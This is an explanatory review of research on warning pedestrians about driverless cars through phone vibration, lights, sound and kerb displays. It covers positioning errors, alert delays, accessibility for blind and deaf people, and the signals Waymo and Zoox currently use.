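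Many people seem to doubt that a vibration alone would get their attention. For *Smombie Guardian* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2018), an app that warns phone users about obstacles in their path, 105 people rated four kinds of alert from 1 to 5. Vibration scored 3.0 for effectiveness, behind a pop-up message (4.1) and a red border round the screen (3.7) but ahead of sound (2.75). They also rated it the least obtrusive of the four, which makes it easier to tolerate but also easier to overlook. The respondents were imagining the alerts, and the scenario involved reading on the phone, which favours on-screen alerts.

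Holländer, Krüger and Butz (2020), in *Save the Smombies*, found more enthusiasm for vibration. Eight people browsed pictures while trying early versions of their app, which was meant to help phone users cross the road. All eight said the app did not need sound, because they thought vibration would be enough even when they were not using the phone. Two found the original vibration "too aggressive". Seven said they would probably ignore warnings that looked like ordinary notifications, because other apps already sent them so many.

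The eight participants held the phone and knew what the buzz meant, so they could judge how strong it was but could only guess how well they would notice it from a pocket. Their answers suggest that people will accept a vibrating warning if they can tell it apart from everything else the phone does.

Even a clear warning loses its effect if it comes too often. *Development and Evaluation of Vehicle to Pedestrian (V2P) Safety Interventions* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points to alert fatigue in hospitals and aviation, where staff become desensitised to frequent alarms. Drivers also stop trusting alarms that are often false. The number of false alarms a pedestrian gets depends largely on how precisely the system can locate her.

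### Is she on the pavement or in the road?

A phone usually works out its position from satellite signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and the phone calculates its distance to the satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so very small timing errors matter.

Among tall buildings, a satellite signal may reach the phone only after bouncing off a wall. If the detour adds 30 metres, the satellite seems 30 metres further away, and the calculated position shifts. Buildings on both sides of a street also hide the satellites to the left and right, leaving mainly those overhead and along the street. This makes the position least accurate across the street, the direction that separates the pavement from the traffic.

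A lane is about 3.4 metres wide, while a phone's position is typically accurate to about 5 metres under an open sky. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1 metre back from the kerb, and the error across the street varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The phone places her beyond the kerb about 42% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 metres lowers this only to 31%, and reducing it to about half a metre lowers it to 2%.

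Jain and colleagues concluded that satellite positioning is not precise enough to protect pedestrians, because its errors and delays cause many false warnings. They proposed combining it with the phone's motion sensors and data on how pedestrians move. Holländer and colleagues, who cite this earlier work, hoped that Europe's Galileo satellite system and 5G phone networks would make pedestrian warning apps more practical.

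A driverless car can measure a pedestrian's position much more accurately with its own cameras and laser sensors, but it then has to work out which phone is hers. If three people stand within 2 metres of one another at the kerb, satellite positions may not show which phone belongs to the one stepping out. The car could warn all three, but two of them would get a false alarm.

### Two seconds of delay

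A perfectly accurate warning can still come too late. The table shows what might happen between the moment a car's sensors pick up a pedestrian and the moment she stops walking. The car is doing 50 km/h and she is walking at 1.4 metres per second:

| Step | Time | Car travels | She walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects her and predicts a conflict | 0.5 s | 7 m | 0.7 m |
| The message arrives and the phone starts to vibrate | 0.2 s | 3 m | 0.3 m |
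| She feels the buzz and begins to respond | 0.8 s | 11 m | 1.1 m |
| She comes to a stop | 0.5 s | 7 m | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.0 s | 28 m | 2.8 m |

All the times except the third are assumptions. Participants in the experiment by Yoshida and colleagues took an average of 0.66 seconds to press the button when sitting without the memory task, and 0.83 seconds when walking and doing the task. They were expecting the vibration and had only one possible response. A pedestrian who first wonders whether she has a text message will take longer.

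If the system waits to warn a pedestrian until she steps off the kerb, she will be 2.8 metres into a 3.4-metre lane before she stops. To keep her on the pavement, it has to warn her when she is about 3 metres from the kerb. Many pavements are no wider than that, so almost everyone walking along the street is within range, including people who don't intend to cross. Waiting for clearer evidence that she will cross reduces false alarms but leaves her too little time to react.

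### Phones that never get the message

Some pedestrians, including many young children, don't have a phone with them. Others have a flat battery or have turned vibration off. A crossing app also has to keep checking the phone's location, which drains the battery. The user has to allow this location tracking and leave it on.

Phone makers limit what an app can do in the background. *Reducing distracted pedestrian behavior using Bluetooth beacon technology* (Schwebel, Hasan and colleagues, 2021) describes how these limits affected a trial of StreetBit, an app that reminded distracted pedestrians at a street corner to look up. On Android phones, its warning covered the middle of the screen until the user dismissed it. Apple's rules allowed only a small banner at the top, which disappeared after a few seconds. In the weeks when warnings were active, 69% of distracted Android users acknowledged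 receiving them, compared with 16% of distracted iPhone users.

A V2P link also needs equipment at both ends. If half of pedestrians used the app and half of vehicles broadcast their positions, the app would cover only a quarter of encounters. A driverless fleet's operator could equip all its cars, but pedestrians would still get no warning about an unequipped van in the next lane. They would also need one app that worked with every company's cars.

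Some designs don't need a connected car. StreetBit used small Bluetooth transmitters on lampposts and street signs, which let the phone detect when it was about 8 metres from the corner. This solved much of the positioning problem at one junction, but the app had no information about traffic, so it gave the same reminder whether or not a car was coming.

WalkSafe, an Android app from 2011, used the phone's camera to look for vehicles. It could detect cars up to 50 metres away and warned the user with a strong vibration, according to Owano (2011) in *WalkSafe app shields smartphone pedestrians*. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so the warning could arrive in time. But the camera has to face the traffic, as Discover's *the app that looks both ways for you* notes. The app may therefore work for someone holding the phone to her ear during a call, but not for someone looking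 down at the screen or carrying the phone in a pocket.

### Do people obey a warning from their phone?

Experiments on phone warnings have had mixed results, and most of them combined vibration with a message on the screen or a sound.

After their pilot, Holländer and colleagues tested the app with 24 people, who watched videos of cars approaching at 30 km/h while browsing pictures on a phone. They moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross. The app displayed a red or green bar at the edge of the screen, a small traffic light, or a map of nearby cars. The phone also vibrated once, for a fifth of a second, when the situation changed from safe to unsafe.

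Participants made safe decisions significantly more often with the app than without it, and found the task less demanding. All 24 said they would use it, and they preferred the coloured bars. This is good evidence that guidance on a phone can help people who are already looking at the phone. The vibration's contribution is unclear because it always came with something on the screen. The guidance was also based on filmed cars whose behaviour the researchers already knew, so satellite errors and network delays could not affect it.

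StreetBit's trial took place at a busy street corner beside a university in Birmingham, Alabama. The researchers recorded 34,923 crossings by 385 people over ten weeks. The app gave warnings only in weeks four to six. Users saw the warning on the screen or heard a recorded voice, but felt no vibration.

Overall, the warnings made no difference. Users were distracted on 74% of crossings before the warnings, 75% while they were active and 74% afterwards. The exception was Android users who had been distracted on more than three quarters of their crossings, whose rate fell from 87% to 70% during the warnings and was 76% afterwards. The rate for iPhone users with similar habits hardly changed, going from 86% to 85%, which suggests that the full-screen warning explains the drop among Android users.

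Schwebel and colleagues think the trial understated the benefit because people looked at their phones out of curiosity, to see whether the warning would appear. That would explain why distraction rose among users who had seldom been distracted before. It is also possible that a warning people can easily dismiss does little. In either case, the trial suggests that a phone warning has to interrupt users to change their behaviour, and a brief buzz interrupts them much less than a blocked screen does.

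Cummings and colleagues tested a more forceful alert on a closed test road in North Carolina. Thirty people walked towards the road while solving mazes on a phone, and a real car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h). The phone showed a stop sign, vibrated, and played four blasts of a car horn through their earphones. The researchers stopped participants at the kerb and asked whether they would have kept going. Each person did this 30 times.

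Participants kept walking or said they would have crossed in 20% of trials when the alert came on time, with the car five seconds away, and in 33% (16 of 49) when it came late, with the car three seconds away. They also judged 49% of the late alerts to be on time, so they often did not realise how close the car was.

An adult takes about 2.7 seconds to cross one lane, so five seconds is enough, and some of the crossings after a timely alert might have ended safely. The experiment had no trials without an alert, so it can't show how many dangerous crossings the alert prevented. It does show that people may ignore a warning they can see, hear and feel. A person at the roadside triggered every alert by hand, so the results don't include the faults of a working V2P link.

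Researchers at the University of Iowa found a similar problem in a traffic simulator. Participants texted while crossing a virtual road, and the phone sounded a loud warning when they were about to cross dangerously. Popular Science's *Can your smartphone stop you from getting hit by a car?* reports that people heeded warnings before they set off, but almost never turned back once they had started to move. They also looked at the road less with the warning system. One of the researchers, Joseph Kearney, worried that they were leaving the decision to the phone.

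More than a third of the 300 crossings ended in a collision, according to Popular Science. Cummings and colleagues report 59% for what appears to be the same research, possibly because the two figures cover different groups or conditions. Both rates are alarming, although people judge distances less accurately in simulators than on real roads.

The Iowa laboratory also tested 66 people aged 65 to 84, using phone alerts they could see, hear and feel. One group was alerted when it was safe to cross, a second when it was not safe, and a third received no alerts. In *A Road-Crossing Guidance Smartphone Application Study Suggests Using Permissive Alerts*, the U.S. Department of Transportation reports that participants followed the "safe to cross" alerts but often ignored the "not safe" ones. Nearly half of the group that received "not safe" alerts called the app annoying.

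Without alerts, these older adults cautiously let usable gaps in traffic go by, so the "safe to cross" alerts saved them time. The alerts also led them to accept smaller gaps. That is reasonable in a simulator, where the computer has the exact position of every car and can allow for each person's walking speed. On a real street, a mistaken alert could send a pedestrian who follows it in front of a car.

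The best evidence for vibration comes from wristbands. *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (Sahaï, Labeye and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual-reality trial in which participants made fewer decisions that led to a collision when they wore a wristband that vibrated if crossing would be unsafe. A wristband touches one of the most sensitive parts of the body, and it does not buzz for text messages unless someone connects it to a phone. The vibration also came before people set off, when the Iowa texters were still willing to heed a warning. But like the other simulator studies, the trial did not require locating real people and cars.

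### What should a pedestrian conclude from silence?

In the app by Holländer and colleagues, a vibration meant that crossing was no longer safe. A pedestrian who gets used to this may assume it is safe to cross when her phone is still, even if the battery is flat, the connection has failed, the approaching car is not connected, or she hasn't felt the vibration through her coat.

Suppose a pedestrian misses her phone's vibration and steps out when a car at 50 km/h is 15 metres away. If the car starts to brake hard after 0.3 seconds, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it will still hit her at about 23 km/h. It could have stopped in time from 20 metres away. Braking can therefore prevent some collisions after a missed warning, but not when the car is too close.

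Sahaï and colleagues gave vibration the opposite meaning in a questionnaire about imagined encounters with cars. The phone vibrated when the car was giving way, so a pedestrian who missed the signal would only have to wait longer, as with the bell in Dey's study.

False buzzes become the greater danger with this design. A pedestrian could mistake a text message, or a phantom vibration caused by a rustling trouser leg, for a signal that the car is stopping. In the earlier example, 60 of the woman's 64 daily buzzes had nothing to do with cars. Most would come when she was nowhere near a road, but a single one at the kerb could mislead her.

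A distinctive pattern would reduce this risk. So would using the buzz only to mean "look up", because a sighted pedestrian could then check the car's movement. A blind pedestrian can't check the movement of a silent car, so a buzz that means "the car is giving way" is safer for him, provided he can feel it clearly and never mistakes it for a message. A wristband used only for crossing roads comes closer to meeting those conditions than a phone in a pocket.

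## Does combining channels close the gaps?

A vibration on the wrist can reach a pedestrian who has missed both a light and a spoken message, so many designers propose using several channels at once. The benefit depends on how often the same people miss all of them.

### What a second channel adds

Suppose, for illustration, that pedestrians miss a car's light 30% of the time and its voice 20%. If the causes are independent, pedestrians miss both 6% of the time (0.30 × 0.20).

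The causes are often connected, though. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is watching a video on her phone with headphones on, and always misses both signals. For the overall rates to stay at 30% and 20%, everyone else must miss the light about 22% of the time and the voice about 11%. Those people miss both only about 2.5% of the time, but including the video watchers raises the overall figure to 12%, twice the original estimate. In the worst case, everyone who misses the voice also misses the light, so 20% miss both, the same as with the voice alone.

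Suppose the car can also make the pedestrian's phone vibrate, and pedestrians miss the vibration 40% of the time, more often than either of the other signals. If those failures were independent of the others, adding vibration would reduce the 12% to about 5%. But the video watchers are holding their phones. If they miss the vibration only 5% of the time, pedestrians miss all three signals in about 1.5% of encounters. A channel can therefore be worth adding despite poor average performance if it works for people who miss the other signals.

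Extra channels don't correct the car's own mistakes. If its software fails to detect the pedestrian in 1% of encounters, every signal meant for her fails in those encounters, so the overall failure rate cannot fall below 1%. Each channel must also carry the full message to back up the others, unlike in Mahadevan's mixed prototype, where the phone and the light conveyed different information.

### Who can use which channel?

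| Person or condition | Light | Sound | Vibration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind | Works if the message doesn't rely on colour | Works | Works | Strong on colour vision, weak on real car signals |
| Blind | Fails | Works if the street is quiet enough | Works with a device | Light certain, sound from small studies, vibration weak |
| Deaf | Works | Fails, or works partly with a hearing aid | Works with a device | Fair for light and sound, very weak for vibration |
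| Deafblind | Fails | Fails | Works with a device | Very weak |
| Looking at a phone | Weakened | Works without headphones | Works if the phone is in the hand | Good for light, mixed for phone warnings |
| Loud street | Works | Weakened | Works | Fair |
| Bright sun | Weakened | Works | Works | Mostly calculation |
| No phone or wearable | Works | Works | Fails | Certain |

In every row, at least one channel still works, which is a good reason to use all three. But several rows can apply to the same person. A blind man on a loud street may have only vibration left, and if his phone is at home, he gets no signal at all. Deafblind pedestrians never have a backup for vibration. The people who most need vibration also need a charged, connected device, which the car cannot provide.

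### Deaf people and talking cars

In a companion study to their experiment on street noise, Xu and colleagues examined whether deaf pedestrians gain anything from a car that speaks. They started with two online focus groups of six people each. Half of the 12 participants were deaf or hard of hearing, and the others researched accessibility or worked on vehicle interfaces.

The groups watched videos of six visual designs and ranked them. A pulsing light strip came first, with an average rank of 2.25, just ahead of text (2.50) and a pedestrian symbol (2.58). The lowest-ranked design, at 5.50, was a small windscreen light that pointed at the pedestrian to show that the car had detected her. Participants also wanted sound for blind people and more than one visual signal on each car. A colour-blind pedestrian could then read the text, a dyslexic one could watch the light, and both would have a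 backup if one signal broke.

In the main experiment, 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and 16 hearing people crossed a virtual two-lane street, where one driverless car gave way. The car had no visual signal, a light strip, a strip with the words "SLOWING" and then "STOPPED", or a strip with a standing and then a walking figure. Participants tried each version with and without speech, crossing twice each time.

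| Visual signal | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Trust (1 to 5) | Time from the car starting to slow until the pedestrian stepped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 3.30 | 7.1 s |
| Strip | 1.30 | 3.78 | 6.4 s |
| Strip and words | 2.12 | 4.30 | 6.0 s |
| Strip and figure | 2.01 | 4.25 | 6.1 s |

Speech raised perceived safety from 1.17 to 1.68 on average but had no significant effect on when people stepped out. It helped most when the car gave no visual signal, raising the car's usefulness rating from 0.07 to 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2. When the car also displayed words, the rating rose only from 1.44 to 1.59. This fits the case for redundancy, since a second channel should matter most when the first is missing.

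All the hearing participants could hear the speech, but only 9 of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants could, even though the virtual street had only light background noise. None of the four who used sign language could make out the words from the sound alone. Two of them heard a voice they couldn't understand but could match it to the word "STOPPED" on the display, and one of the two said this "helped me go". A sound that someone can't understand on its own can therefore help to confirm a visual message.

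The other two sign-language users heard nothing while crossing, but one of the two could hear the message when the researchers replayed it afterwards. Xu and colleagues suspect inattentional deafness, in which concentrating on something visual makes a person miss a sound. One case is very weak evidence, but if the effect is common, light and sound are not fully independent even for people with good sight and hearing, because watching the car closely makes its spoken message easier to miss.

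The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for longer than the hearing participants (5.0 seconds versus 3.3). They may have been more cautious because they couldn't rely on hearing, but they were also 20 years older on average. They rated visual signals 6.4 out of 7 for necessity and sound 4.3. Seven of them doubted that sound would work well in real traffic.

The results are good evidence that several visual signals on one car can help deaf pedestrians, and that speech does most of them little harm. One man found the speech distracting and caught only the word "stopped". The experiment had one yielding car and no other pedestrians, so it could not test how people manage when several cars flash and speak at the same time.

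### A combination that discouraged people from crossing

A second channel may be less helpful for people with intellectual disabilities. For *Evaluation of Common External Communication Concepts of Automated Vehicles*, Haimerl, Colley and Riener (2022) recruited 120 people for an online survey and analysed answers from 106, half of whom had an intellectual disability. Sheltered workshops in Germany helped recruit the disabled participants, and staff could help them with the questions.

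Each participant watched four 12-second videos of a driverless car giving way. The car had a green light on its front, an electronic sound that pulsed once a second, both signals, or neither. After each video, participants said whether they would cross.

The sound alone had no significant effect on either group. Among people without a disability, the light multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 19 compared with no signal, and the light and sound together multiplied them by about 75. For people with an intellectual disability, the multipliers derived from the same statistical model are about 8 for the light but less than 2 for the combination. Adding the sound therefore seems to have removed most of the light's effect for this group.

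These effect sizes are very uncertain, and the figure of 75 could plausibly be anything from 9 to 600. But the two groups did differ significantly in how they responded to the combination. Haimerl and colleagues suggest that people with intellectual disabilities often have less working memory, so two simultaneous signals may overload them.

The choice of sound is at least as good an explanation. The researchers chose a pulse that "expresses danger or generates caution" and paired it with a green light that meant the car was giving way. Some participants took the sound as a warning, and on some computers it was distorted or barely audible. People with an intellectual disability also rated the combination almost as practical as the light alone (6.20 out of 7 against 6.33), which would be surprising if the combination had overloaded them. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against pairing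 contradictory signals than against using two channels.

Saying "no" was not a dangerous answer, but a pedestrian who hesitates at every crossing will find it harder to travel alone.

### Does touch add anything?

Recent tests that include touch have mostly involved passengers. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, blind and partially sighted people tried touch-based devices in a laboratory focus group but preferred voice, and the researchers suggest reconsidering the role of touch in driverless cars. PATHFINDER, which helped blind passengers get out of a car, did better than sound alone. But it added both light and touch, so the comparison could not show how much touch contributed.

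These results may not apply to pedestrians. A pedestrian beside building work may not hear a voice that would be easy to hear inside a closed car. Pedestrians may also have to work out which of several cars the voice is coming from, which passengers don't.

People react quickly to vibrations they can feel. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* summarises an experiment in which drivers leaving their lane responded faster to vibrations than to sounds, and another in which people responded faster to crash warnings given by vibration than by light or sound. But a driver is always touching the seat, while a pedestrian's phone may be in a bag, where they might not feel it vibrate.

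Engineers are already designing systems that combine light, sound and vibration. *Edge-intelligent safelink-V2X* describes one that would use all three to warn both a driver and a pedestrian. For driverless cars, a useful experiment would give blind, deaf and distracted pedestrians each signal alone and then all three together, on a noisy street with several cars. One of Xu's deaf participants suggested a vibrating bracelet or watch, and the researchers recommend testing touch next.

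### The costs of extra signals

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether combined signals work better than single ones. Xu and colleagues cite a virtual-reality comparison of 12 designs in which people found combinations safer and more satisfying, and a Wizard-of-Oz study in which people understood light and sound together best. But Dey and colleagues found no such advantage in their 2024 video study, and participants' comments suggested that combined signals can overwhelm people.

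One drawback of combining channels is that pedestrians have more to attend to. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) used written scenarios to test an interface with many features, including a text display, an external speedometer, a pedestrian silhouette and sounds. Participants felt safer with it and chose to cross more often and earlier, but its designers admit that it was "busy". Because the scenarios were written, nobody had to take in all the features while a real car approached.

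How a pedestrian combines the signals matters too. Suppose three signals each reach her 90% of the time, independently. She gets the message 99.9% of the time if she acts on any one of them, but only 73% of the time if she waits for all three, as some people did with Mahadevan's mixed prototype.

If a pedestrian acts on any one signal, adding channels makes her more likely to act on a false one. Suppose each channel falsely indicates that the car is stopping in 1% of encounters, because she mistakes a text message for the car's vibration or hears a bell from another car. With three channels, she gets at least one false message in about 3% of encounters. Stopping for a single warning is reasonable, but before stepping out she should check the signal against the car's movement. A blind pedestrian often can't make that check, so he has the strongest reason to want two signals that agree.

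Signals also arrive at different times. In Xu's companion study, the light strip began to pulse as the car slowed, but the first spoken message started 1.5 seconds later and lasted 1.3 seconds. A car braking gently from 50 km/h would cover 27 metres of its 32-metre stopping distance before the message ended. A pedestrian who waited for the voice would lose most of the time the light had saved.

Delays become dangerous when the car changes its plan. Suppose it starts to give way, then has to pull out around a cyclist. It can switch off its light immediately, but a spoken "I'm stopping" may still be playing, and a buzz sent half a second earlier may just be reaching the pedestrian's phone. Designers could reduce the risk by keeping messages short and making the phone ignore outdated ones.

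Differences in wording can confuse people even when the signals mean the same thing. Xu's car displayed "SLOWING" while its voice said "I'm deaccelerating", and participants asked for simpler words that matched. Unlike the other problems, this is easy to fix, and fixing it would especially help people who catch only part of the speech.

### Lights in the kerb

Designers can also move the signal off the car. *Take It to the Curb* (Holländer, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2022) proposed putting LEDs in the kerbstones. The kerb glows green where it is safe to cross and red where it is not, and the coloured sections move along the street with the traffic. A pedestrian can check one signal that covers every lane, instead of reading a separate message on each car.

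In a virtual-reality test, 18 people crossed a road 7.2 metres wide while up to four driverless cars approached at 30 km/h. They crossed with the kerb lights, with projections on the road in front of each car, or with no signal. The projections showed orange waves when a car was moving and a cyan crosswalk when it stopped.

Participants spent about two seconds less on the road with the kerb lights than with no signal. The projections reduced the time by about half a second, but this difference was not statistically significant. Holländer and colleagues explain that people using the projections often started crossing when one car stopped, then had to stand in the road until the next lane was clear. One participant saw a crosswalk projected in the far lane, started walking, and was hit by a simulated car in the near lane.

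Time spent on the road is a sensible measure of safety, but the single collision is weak evidence. Participants did not clearly feel safer with the kerb lights, and they tended to rate the lights as less intuitive than the projections, though the difference was not significant. In a separate task, 11 people drew walking routes on pictures of busier streets, and were about 11 seconds faster with the kerb lights. The lights may therefore take some learning but be easier to use in complicated traffic.

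Kerb lights solve several problems that lights on cars don't. Pedestrians don't have to work out which car is signalling or whom the signal is for. Kerb lights can also warn about a car hidden behind a van. Someone looking down at a phone may notice them, as people noticed the flashing lights at the New Zealand railway crossing. They also don't encourage a pedestrian to cross when only one lane is clear.

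However, red and green are a particularly bad choice for colour-blind pedestrians here, because any part of the kerb can be either colour. Holländer and colleagues excluded people with colour deficiencies from the test and suggest adding patterns or differences in brightness. They also suggest sound for blind pedestrians. The sound could come from one place beside the pedestrian, as at existing traffic lights, so they wouldn't have to listen to several cars.

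The more serious difficulty is that the kerb needs accurate information about all the traffic. The experiment assumed that every vehicle was driverless and connected. If one van were unconnected, the kerb could glow green in front of it. A fault in the kerb system could also mislead everyone on the street, rather than just the people near one car with a faulty lamp. Cities would also have to install and maintain the lights, and streets without them would still need signals on the cars.

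### Signals sent to a hearing aid or wheelchair

Many modern hearing aids have Bluetooth, so a car could send its message as a sound in the wearer's ear without disturbing anyone else. Asha, Brierley and colleagues (2022) explored this idea in *Audio Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* through four one-hour sessions between two of the researchers, one of whom had worn hearing aids for 50 years.

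They chose situations in which the pedestrian might not see the car, such as when a large parked vehicle hides it or it turns a corner from behind her. They also considered cars reversing in a car park. For each situation they made prototype sounds from tones, rhythms and speech. An approaching car starts with a quiet tone that grows louder, to avoid startling the pedestrian. When it is safe to cross, she hears a different tone or a spoken message, followed by a rhythm that continues until she reaches the other side. To prevent overlapping messages from several cars, one car would send a single message for all of them.

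Sending a car's sounds straight to a pedestrian's hearing aid would largely solve the problem of street noise and stop the aid from filtering out a bell. But the wearer can't naturally tell where the car is from a sound sent this way. Asha and colleagues suggest that users could choose to mute outside noise while important messages play, but this might also stop them from hearing a car that isn't connected to the aid. Most people who would benefit from a hearing aid don't wear one, and the researchers had yet to test the sounds with other users.

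Asha's group also worked on signals for people in wheelchairs. *Views from the Wheelchair* (Asha, Smith and colleagues, 2020), an early design study, highlighted visual displays, changes to the wheelchair and creative use of street infrastructure. The group first developed ideas with interaction designers and built prototypes in virtual reality, then evaluated them with a powered-wheelchair user (Asha, *Designing Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*).

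That evaluation lasted five weeks. *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (Asha, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that the wheelchair user was on the research team and helped develop interfaces for the car, the chair and the street. One experienced person can spot problems that other designers overlook, but cannot show how often a signal would work for wheelchair users in general.

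A powered wheelchair avoids some of a phone's weaknesses. It has a large battery and stays in contact with its user, so a vibrating seat or armrest would be harder to miss than a phone in a bag. Some wheelchair users have reduced feeling in their legs or back, though, so designers would need to let them choose where they feel the vibration. The chair would still depend on a connection to every relevant car.

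Augmented-reality headsets, which add images to the wearer's view of the street, could show each pedestrian a private message. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026) reports an outdoor demonstration in Aveiro, Portugal, in which a pedestrian used speech and gestures to make requests to a driverless vehicle and saw its reply in the headset. The pedestrian can tell which vehicle has responded without finding a lamp on its bumper. The demonstration showed that the equipment can work outdoors, but not that ordinary pedestrians would use it safely. Few people wear these headsets in the street, and a blind pedestrian would need the reply as sound or vibration.

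## Which signals do driverless cars use today, and how much does a missed one matter?

Driverless taxis on public roads use only a few of the signals that researchers have tested, and several of those are meant to help passengers find the right car. A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a driverless taxi still relies mainly on how it moves.

The industry once planned more elaborate signals. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in 2013, covers electronic signs, lights, a loudspeaker and a physical signalling device to show pedestrians what the car is about to do. In a passage quoted by Time, Google reasoned that stopping without a driver's gestures "may not be sufficiently reassuring to the pedestrian". Yet by late 2018 its driverless-car business, now called Waymo, had put no special signals on its cars, according to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals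 remain a work in progress* (2018). At the time, Ford was using a blinking screen above the windscreen, the start-up Drive.ai had screens showing English text, and Uber was exploring lights, sounds and projections. None of those three programmes survives under its original owner, so today's signals are largely the choices of the companies that stayed in the driverless-car business.

These are the main signals that Waymo and Zoox, two American robotaxi companies, have described:

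| Company | Signal | Mainly for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Two coloured letters on the roof | Rider | Finding the right car |
| Waymo | Melody or horn, started from the app | Rider | Finding the car by ear |
| Waymo | Moving grey and white rectangles on the roof | Pedestrian in front | The car is giving way |
| Waymo | Yellow pedestrian symbol on the roof | Drivers behind | Someone is crossing ahead |
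| Waymo | Icon of a person getting in or out | Cyclists and others nearby | A door may open |
| Zoox | Turn signals and brake lights | Everyone | What the car will do next |
| Zoox | Flashing amber lights | Everyone | Caution |
| Zoox | Recorded speech | People near the car | Instructions and warnings |
| Zoox | Green indicators | Emergency services | The car is driving itself |

Only the moving rectangles are specifically for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross.

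### Waymo's roof display

Waymo's cars have a roof dome that holds a laser sensor and is covered in LEDs. According to Tran and colleagues, the company began using the LEDs in 2020 to help riders identify their car. The rider picks two letters and their colours in the app, and the dome displays them at the pickup point.

Blind riders can't see letters on a car, so Waymo first let riders sound the horn. Some were reluctant to use it because they didn't want to attract attention or annoy people. Waymo then introduced a repeating high-pitched piano melody with bursts of bells, which it found easier to hear from a distance (Waymo, 2022). High notes are harder to hear for riders with age-related hearing loss, but they can still sound the horn from the app.

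Signals for other people came later. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes the introduction of two messages on the dome, the rectangles for pedestrians and the yellow symbol for drivers behind. The yellow symbol is for drivers who might overtake a stopped car without realising that someone is crossing in front of it, a danger that most research designs don't address. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) describes a further signal, the icons for an opening door. Opening doors are a common cause of injury to cyclists in San Francisco.

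Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, explained the thinking behind the pedestrian signal in a talk, the Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025). The company tries to signal mainly through the car's movement. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, for example, the car edges forward to show that it is about to take its turn. But when Waymo asked pedestrians which encounters left them unsure, they named those in which the car was coming to a stop or had already stopped and so gave them no movement to read.

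The dome therefore displays a forward-facing signal at stop signs, though not at traffic lights. Powell said the signal is meant to convey that the car has seen the pedestrian and that "it's okay to cross". The second message comes close to an instruction, which reviewers and ISO advise against because the car can't ensure that other traffic will stop. Stop signs are among the safer places for such a message, since drivers on the other roads often have to stop too, but one could still roll through.

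Moving grey and white rectangles don't depend on colour vision, but they are abstract, so people have to learn what they mean. Waymo studies recordings of real encounters to find out whether the signal changes what pedestrians do. Powell gave no results, and said the company had only begun to "scratch the surface".

Waymo describes no sound to go with the rectangles, so a blind pedestrian at the same stop sign gets no information from them. According to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026), its newest vehicle, the Ojai, has braille labels, screen-reader compatibility and a handle on the seat. These features are all for passengers. The announcement mentions no signal for pedestrians, although the car may well have one.

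### The only vibration is for riders

Waymo's driverless service already uses phone vibration. Its app guides riders to their car with visual, audio and haptic (touch) cues, according to the help page *Accessibility features*.

Buzzing a rider's phone when her car has parked avoids nearly every weakness of a vibrating warning for pedestrians. She has the app open and is probably holding the phone, so she is likely to feel the buzz and know what it means. The company knows which phone is hers because she booked the ride. A two-second delay does no harm because the car is parked. If the position is 5 metres off, she can play the melody to find the car.

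Tran and colleagues examined ten deployments of external signals on passenger vehicles and described no vibrating warning for pedestrians in any of them. Of seven patents, only Nissan's included touch.

### Zoox's lights and recorded voice

Amazon's Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Its robotaxi has no steering wheel and can drive in either direction, so its front and back are the same shape. A pedestrian therefore can't tell from its outline which way it will set off. The 2026 version has reflectors that change colour to distinguish the front from the rear, according to Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*.

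For ordinary driving, Zoox relies on lights that people already know. Amazon says other drivers can tell what the robotaxi will do next from its turn signals and brake lights. But a pedestrian in front of the car who wants to know whether it is stopping can't see its brake lights.

Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and firefighters, describes several further signals. Hazard lights or part of the headlights may flash amber as a caution. Small indicators on the panels at each end of the car glow green when it is driving itself, and are orange, purple or unlit when it is not. A colour-blind firefighter could confuse green with orange and attach a tow strap to a car that is still driving itself. Zoox tells responders to telephone the company as well as check the lights, so they do not have to rely on the lights alone. A pedestrian could mistake the green light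 for permission to cross, because people in the colour experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues strongly associated green on the front of a car with that meaning.

The car can also play recorded messages, such as "The vehicle is about to move. Please stay back." A remote operator who can see the situation plays each message. This is a sensible way to deal with a crowd around a stranded robotaxi, but an operator won't play one for every pedestrian at every crossing.

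Zoox's design director, Chris Stoffel, told The Robot Report that sound was probably the signal the company used most, because it works by day or night and can reach a distracted person who steps into the road. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company's latest robotaxi has a speaker and microphone on the door for two-way conversation. A blind pedestrian could in principle use them to ask a remote operator whether the car was waiting for him, but he would first have to walk up to it and find the door without knowing what the car would do next.

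### Movement in China, turquoise lamps at Mercedes

China's robotaxis seem to use even fewer signals. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely used external interface on the cars of Baidu Apollo or Pony.ai, which signal mainly through their movement. WeRide, a third Chinese company, used a conventional horn to suit local driving habits. The review covered research papers in English only and found little documentation of Chinese deployments, so it may have missed some signals.

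Pedestrians in China may lose more time than those elsewhere by relying on a car's movement as a signal. Carmona and colleagues report that pedestrians there prefer to wait until a vehicle has stopped, because they don't trust it to give way. If they treat robotaxis the same way, they gain little from a car that slows early and gently.

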